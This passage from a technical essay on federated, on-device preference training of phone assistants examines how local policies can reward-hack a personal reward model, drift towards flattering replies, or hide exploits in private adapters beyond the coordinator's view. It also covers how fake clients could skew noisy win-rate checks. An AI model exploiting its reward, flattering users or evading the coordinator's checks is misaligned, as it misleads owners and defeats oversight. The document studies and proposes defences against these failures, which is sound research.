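In practice, some of what the phone learns will leak through the upload. The adapter starts at zero, so the first updates reveal as much as they would without it, and with only a few steps per round it may never fully converge. Jiang and Sarkar also attach adapters only to the attention layers, so whatever the phone learns in other layers still appears in the upload. But even a small adapter can hold a lot. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, held hidden topics and secret codes, although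 those adapters covered more layers. Jiang and Sarkar use rank 8 by default.

The experiment had five clients with 120 comparisons each and a model of about 82 million parameters. The squared distance between the clients' gradients fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200 over 70 rounds. Part of this decline reflects general progress in training, but the researchers would also expect it if the adapters were absorbing the differences between clients. An outlier test on those updates would have had smaller and smaller differences to detect. The clients' accuracy on the comparisons they had trained on rose from between 30% and 60% to between 75% and 85%, but this could have happened whether or not the policies wrote better replies.

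Private adapters have a safety advantage, because an exploit that stays in one phone's adapter does not spread to other owners through the shared model. But that phone's owner gets the exploit's full effect, and only a check that runs on her phone can examine the adapter.

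## What can be changed on the device and in the protocol

Unlike the coordinator, the phone has access to its owner's real questions and the replies she got, and can collect her opinions of those replies. A developer can use this evidence on the phone, send a small part of it to the coordinator, or redesign the protocol so that less of the training happens where the coordinator cannot observe it. The easiest measure is to limit how far the policy can move, which requires no new evidence.

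### A divergence cap in practice

The phone counts its comparisons, M, and computes a budget from the rule K = log(pM). It then trains until the policy is K nats from the reference policy. To measure the distance, it samples replies from the current policy and averages log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If these values have a standard deviation of 3 nats, 200 replies give a standard error of about 0.2 nats.

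The reference has to be the original model, because a cap measured from the latest shared model resets every round. If all training goes into low-rank adapters, the phone can recover the original model by switching them off, so it doesn't need a separate copy of it.

However, the shared model may have moved further from the original than one phone's data would justify. A thousand phones with 50 comparisons each have 50,000 in total, enough to justify a distance of 10.8 nats at p = 1, while one phone has enough for only 3.9. Limiting every phone to 3.9 nats from the original would make each one undo what the model had learned from the others. It would work better for the coordinator to limit the shared model according to the total number of comparisons, and for each phone to limit its private adapter according to its own number.

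An average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. A policy that does not change on nine prompts in ten can move 39 nats on the tenth and still average 3.9, so the phone should check the largest values as well as the mean.

Such a cap might give up much of the possible improvement. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tracked a gold score. In one run with ordinary reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked at about 100 nats. They tried between 116,000 and 2.3 million comparisons, for which log M is only 12 to 15. Some limit is still necessary, because with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) the gold score collapsed under both ordinary training and their own more cautious method.

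Even a well-chosen cap leaves room for harmful changes, such as the switch to long-winded replies in the earlier example.

### Comparisons that training did not use

A phone could set aside ten of its 50 comparisons and test the reward model on them. If the reward model is frozen, though, its accuracy on those ten stays the same however long the policy trains, so the test cannot show when to stop training the policy.

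Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't reliably show whether the reward model is safe to use. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with their own, InfoRM. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the two predicted held-out choices about helpfulness almost equally well, at 73.7% and 73.6%. But GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM on 75.5% of helpfulness prompts and the policy trained with the ordinary model on only 8.6%. Held-out comparisons test a reward model on old replies, so they are weak evidence of how well it will judge the new replies that training produces. In the experiments by Ono and colleagues, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on the policy's own replies fell towards 50% as divergence grew.

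A useful test compares new replies with old ones on the owner's own prompts. Beth, who was about to borrow money, would choose the new reply about 39% of the time. She would have to make about 83 comparisons to place that rate two standard errors below 50%. At one a day, this would take twelve weeks, so the phone would have to train much less often than every night or run for a long time without a test result.

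Yang and colleagues give a formal version of such a test for agents that receive shared knowledge from other clients. A client adds one item at a time and keeps it only if the measured gain in utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 2e, where

e = √(((m + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n))

Here m is the number of items, n is the number of held-out tasks, and η is the permitted chance of ending up worse off. The formula accounts for the client reusing the same held-out tasks for every decision. A phone could treat each new version of the model as an item. With η = 0.05, one version and 50 tasks, it would accept only gains of at least 0.42. To accept a gain of 0.1, it would need about 880 tasks for one version and about 3,500 for 20 versions.

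Yang and colleagues compare the result with an agent trained without the federation. If that agent has already overoptimized, passing the test means little, so a phone should use the original model as the baseline instead. The utility must also come from the owner, because a test based on the phone's proxy reward would show only that the proxy had risen.

A second reward model, not used in training, could check for overoptimization every night without bothering her. The phone would score its replies with both models and stop training if the first model's score rose while the second's fell. Splitting her 50 comparisons would leave each model with 25, so the coordinator would probably have to supply a second model trained on public data. This second model should be built from a different pretrained model, because reward models with the same pretraining share flaws.

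A public reward model represents general taste, so if it disagrees with the local model, that is a reason to ask the user but doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the local model. The phone should also use the public model sparingly. If it saves hundreds of versions of the policy and keeps the one the public model scores highest, it is optimizing against that model too.

### Training that relies less on a doubtful score

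Other methods keep training but give less weight to scores that the reward model has little basis for. Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, adjusts a version of GRPO in which a reply's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's mean. The sign of A determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely, so a small reward model error can do serious harm if it flips that sign.

SignCert-PO estimates how easily that could happen. Suppose the reward model computes a weighted sum of a reply's features h, and h̄ is the group's mean feature vector. The smallest change in the reward model's final weights that could flip the sign is

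Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. For example, two replies might both have an advantage of 0.5, with one at a distance of 2 from the mean features and the other at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05, so with ε = 0.1 their multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training still makes the reply nearer the mean more likely, but it now makes the farther one less likely.

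The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's replies to reference replies.

| Training method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Three reward models, with a penalty for disagreement (UWO) | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
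| Behaviour-supported regularization (BSPO) | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| Worst plausible reward (AdvPO) | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

In the last column, ordinary training made the policy worse than it was at the start, while SignCert-PO improved it. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings Ono and colleagues tested. It took no more time per step than ordinary training and needed only one reward model, both of which matter on a phone. The penalty for disagreement was much less reliable, although its three reward models were smaller than the single one used in the other methods.

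These results may overstate how well every method works, because the researchers chose each method's settings using the gold model's evaluations, and a phone has no gold model. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest with the least preference data, which is encouraging, but even the smallest dataset had 116,000 comparisons, more than 2,000 times as many as the phone in the running example has.

AdvPO may suit phones better than its results suggest. It uses the reward model's training data to estimate which scores are uncertain. Ono and colleagues consider this a drawback because developers often lack the training data for the reward models they use, but a phone has its owner's comparisons. With 50 comparisons and 768 features, AdvPO could in principle distinguish the feature directions that the owner's comparisons influenced from those they did not, whereas SignCert-PO treats all directions alike.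 However, AdvPO takes about 45% to 50% more time per step.

InfoRM changes the reward model so that it compresses each reply into a short list of numbers and computes the score from that list. Training rewards the list for predicting people's choices and penalizes it for retaining anything else about the text. Miao and colleagues found that replies exploiting the reward model then had lists noticeably different from those of the original model's replies, so they could test for this exploitation without new labels.

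1. The original model writes replies, and the test records the mean and covariance of their compressed lists.
2. For each reply from the trained policy, the test measures the Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which counts a deviation as larger if the original replies hardly varied in that direction.
3. It flags the reply if fewer than 1% of original replies should lie so far out, assuming that the lists follow a normal distribution.
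4. The share of flagged replies is the severity score.

The score stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that exploited the reward model. A phone could compute it every night and stop training if it rises sharply. Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward. On prompts about harmlessness, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost on all four base models.

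To check that the outliers were exploits, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. This check could have missed exploits with other symptoms. They also trained InfoRM on large public preference datasets. With only 50 comparisons, it might discard something the owner cares about or keep something she does not.

Neither SignCert-PO nor the severity score can distinguish Anna's phone from Beth's, because the two phones have the same proxy. These methods can reduce the harm from unreliable reward estimates for unfamiliar replies, but they cannot correct a preference for flattery that the reward model learned accurately from the owner's choices.

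### Borrowing other people's comparisons

A better reward model would reduce the need for this caution. The experiments in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* show how much a client can gain by adapting a shared reward model. The researchers began with 40 simulated clients, split into four equal groups with opposing preferences about humour and about simple versus scholarly language.

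The averaged reward model predicted choices with 50.4% accuracy, about the same as chance. After ten steps of local training, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, higher than the 91.5% for models trained separately on each group. According to the researchers, every client has to learn to recognize jokes, whether or not its owner likes them. Averaging reinforces that skill while the opposing preferences cancel out, so each client then only has to learn whether its owner likes jokes.

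Unequal group sizes disrupt the cancellation. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, the shared model leaned strongly towards the majority, and its accuracy after ten local steps was only 61.8%. In the proposed remedy, FedGD, the coordinator first groups clients by preference, much as in FedBiscuit, and then trains a new shared model, drawing clients equally from each group. This raised accuracy after ten local steps to 92.4%. Doubling the number of rounds without FedGD gave 90.6%, so the imbalance mainly slowed learning.

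Real people's preferences were much harder to predict. The researchers used data from 34 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and a base model with 0.5 billion parameters. After 240 local steps, accuracy was 64.4% with FedGD, 63.0% with plain averaging and 54.6% for clients that trained alone. Each annotator had only 50 test comparisons, so the 1.4-point difference between the two federated methods could easily be chance. The benefit of federated training over training alone is much clearer, though with a 2-billion-parameter model it shrank to 4.7 points (72.4% against 67.7%).

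The annotators averaged over 4,000 comparisons each, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with 50. It also measured only the accuracy of reward models and trained no policy against them. Borrowing may create a new problem, because clients that start from the same reward model will share more of its flaws, and averaging their policies cannot remove shared flaws. Clients also lose some privacy by revealing their taste group to the coordinator.

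### One noisy answer from each owner

The coordinator can check whether a new model serves owners better by asking them to compare its replies with the old model's. On a chosen day, the phone answers one of its owner's questions with both models and shows her the two replies in random order, without labels. She picks the one she prefers, and the phone needs to send the coordinator only one bit, which records whether she chose the new model's reply.

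Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a choice between two replies about politics, though only one bit, can reveal a person's beliefs. Their definition of preference privacy requires that reversing a choice changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Randomized response meets this requirement before the bit leaves the phone, so it is a form of local differential privacy. The phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the true answer 73.1% of the time.

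The coordinator knows the error rate, so it can correct the total. If w is the true win rate and q is the expected share of reported wins, then

q = 0.269 + 0.462w, so w = (q − 0.269)/0.462

When randomized response is used for a simple count, the coordinator can subtract the bias that the flipped labels introduce. Jiang and colleagues object to using it for training because the flipped labels bias DPO. The count does need a larger sample with the noise than without it. A true win rate of 48% produces 49.08% reported wins, so the gap from 50% shrinks from 2 points to 0.92. With n owners, the standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n, so the smaller gap equals two standard errors when n is about 11,700. Without the noise, the 2-point gap equals two standard errors with 2,500 owners.

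| True win rate of the new model | No noise | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2,500 | 4,300 | 11,700 | 41,700 |
| 45% | 400 | 690 | 1,900 | 6,700 |
| 40% | 100 | 170 | 470 | 1,700 |

Samples of this size would detect the decline only about half the time, because the measured gap will often be smaller than the true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 48% win rate at the usual 5% significance level, the coordinator would need about 4,900 owners without noise, or about 23,000 with noise at ε = 1. A large firm could reach that many, but a federation of 30 hospitals would have to ask many staff at each.

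Repeated questions weaken the protection. Jiang and colleagues show that privacy losses add up when a mechanism runs repeatedly on the same data. If an owner answers essentially the same question ten times at ε = 1, the guarantee is only as strong as one answer at ε = 10. With a million phones and 11,700 answers per round, the coordinator could ask each owner about once every 85 rounds.

An overall win rate can be high even if the model harms a few people. To test a group that makes up 2% of owners with the same precision, the coordinator would need answers from 585,000 phones, and each phone would have to know and disclose whether it belonged to the group. Owners may also choose the reply that flatters them. The phone could show some pairs of replies again a few weeks later, when the owner knows how the advice turned out. This would help if the advice led to a bad loan, but less if it supported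 a belief the owner never has reason to question.

Clients can also misreport, and the noise makes false reports more effective. Suppose the true win rate is 48% and some phones always report a win for the new model. Without noise, 3.8% of phones would have to do this to raise the measured rate to 50%. At ε = 1, only 1.8% would have to, because the correction magnifies dishonest reports along with honest ones. Someone who controls many fake phones could therefore hide a real decline or make it look as if one had happened.

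### Moving the policy or its evaluation

The remaining changes let the coordinator see more of what training does. Each requires the phone to give up something different.

| Change to the protocol | What leaves the phone | What the coordinator can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Average the reward models and train the policy at the server | Changes to the reward model's weights | The policy's replies and their scores |
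| Have clients score the server's replies | A score for each reply | The replies, and the scores from each client or group |
| Have clients score the server's proposed rubrics | One number for each rubric | The chosen rubric, in plain language |
| Run agreed evaluation code in attested hardware | Encrypted prompts and replies, unless the code runs on the phone | Statistics about replies to private prompts |

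FedBis and FedBiscuit take the first approach. The coordinator can have an outside judge score the policy's replies throughout training and stop when the scores start to fall. It can also go back to an earlier version, which it cannot do for a policy that exists only on a phone. The coordinator could still miss harmful behaviour that only private prompts trigger. The owner also gets a policy trained on everyone's preferences, unless her phone adapts it further, which brings back the original problem.

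In *FedGRPO* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), clients score the server's answers. The similarly named FGRPO and Fed-GRPO instead train the policy on the clients. The server first uses auxiliary data to estimate which clients are competent to judge each question. It sends those clients several candidate answers with their reasoning, receives a numerical reward for each, and trains on those rewards with a version of GRPO. *FedGRPO* reports results close to those of centralized GRPO with much less communication. The experiments tested domain expertise, though, and a client that is good at judging mathematics has no special knowledge of how much flattery Beth tolerates.

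*APPA* and *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) apply the idea to groups with different preferences. The second paper's method can give more weight to groups whose past rewards are low. For example, two groups with reward histories of 0.9 and 0.4 get weights of about 38% and 62%. A group that already gets high scores, honestly or through an exploit, therefore loses influence, whereas FGRPO rewards a client for a rising score.

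A phone that returns scores never has to send its prompts or its reward model. But the coordinator chooses what the phone scores, so it could learn a lot about the user by sending pairs of responses that differ only in their politics. Adding noise to the scores would limit the leak, but the privacy loss would again add up over many queries. Secure aggregation would hide individual scores, but the coordinator could then not tell which clients disagreed.

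Yang and colleagues outline an approach that reveals less. The coordinator proposes J candidate reward functions, which could be written rubrics such as "answers in the first sentence". Each client measures how well each candidate's scores correlate with its owner's satisfaction on past interactions, then returns the J correlations. The coordinator adopts the candidate with the highest total. With 50 past interactions per client, one client's correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, but the average over 1,000 clients has a standard error below 0.005.

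Anyone can read the winning rubric, so a rule that favours length or agreement would be visible, unlike the same rule inside a neural network. But the selection relies on past replies and recorded satisfaction, and as Beth's proxy showed, a good correlation on past replies does not make a reward safe to optimize. Adding up the correlations also favours the majority's tastes. Yang and colleagues give only the formula for this scheme and report no experiment.

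Attested hardware, such as the trusted execution environments in Google's new federated system, could let the coordinator test the policy on real private prompts.

1. The coordinator publishes a program that compares the old and new models' replies, counts symptoms such as flattery, and releases only totals with added noise.
2. Outside experts inspect the program.
3. Each phone verifies that the hardware is running exactly that program, then sends its encrypted prompts along with any private adapter.
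4. The program generates the replies, scores them and deletes everything except the totals.

This test could examine the policy the owner uses, including the part that never reaches the coordinator. It might also find harmful advice that only certain users receive. If 2% of conversations are harmful and the program recognizes half of those, 10,000 conversations would yield about 100 detections. However, false alarms could obscure these detections unless the program also measures how often it flags the original model's replies.

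The owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who inspected the program, because a flaw in the chip or the program could expose her conversations. Running the program on her phone would keep them there, but a small phone may not have enough memory for a capable judge. The judge also has to detect harm from the text. It might detect that the assistant praised Beth's business plan despite an obvious problem in the figures, but to assess a reply that is only warmer or longer than before, it would still need information about what Beth wanted.
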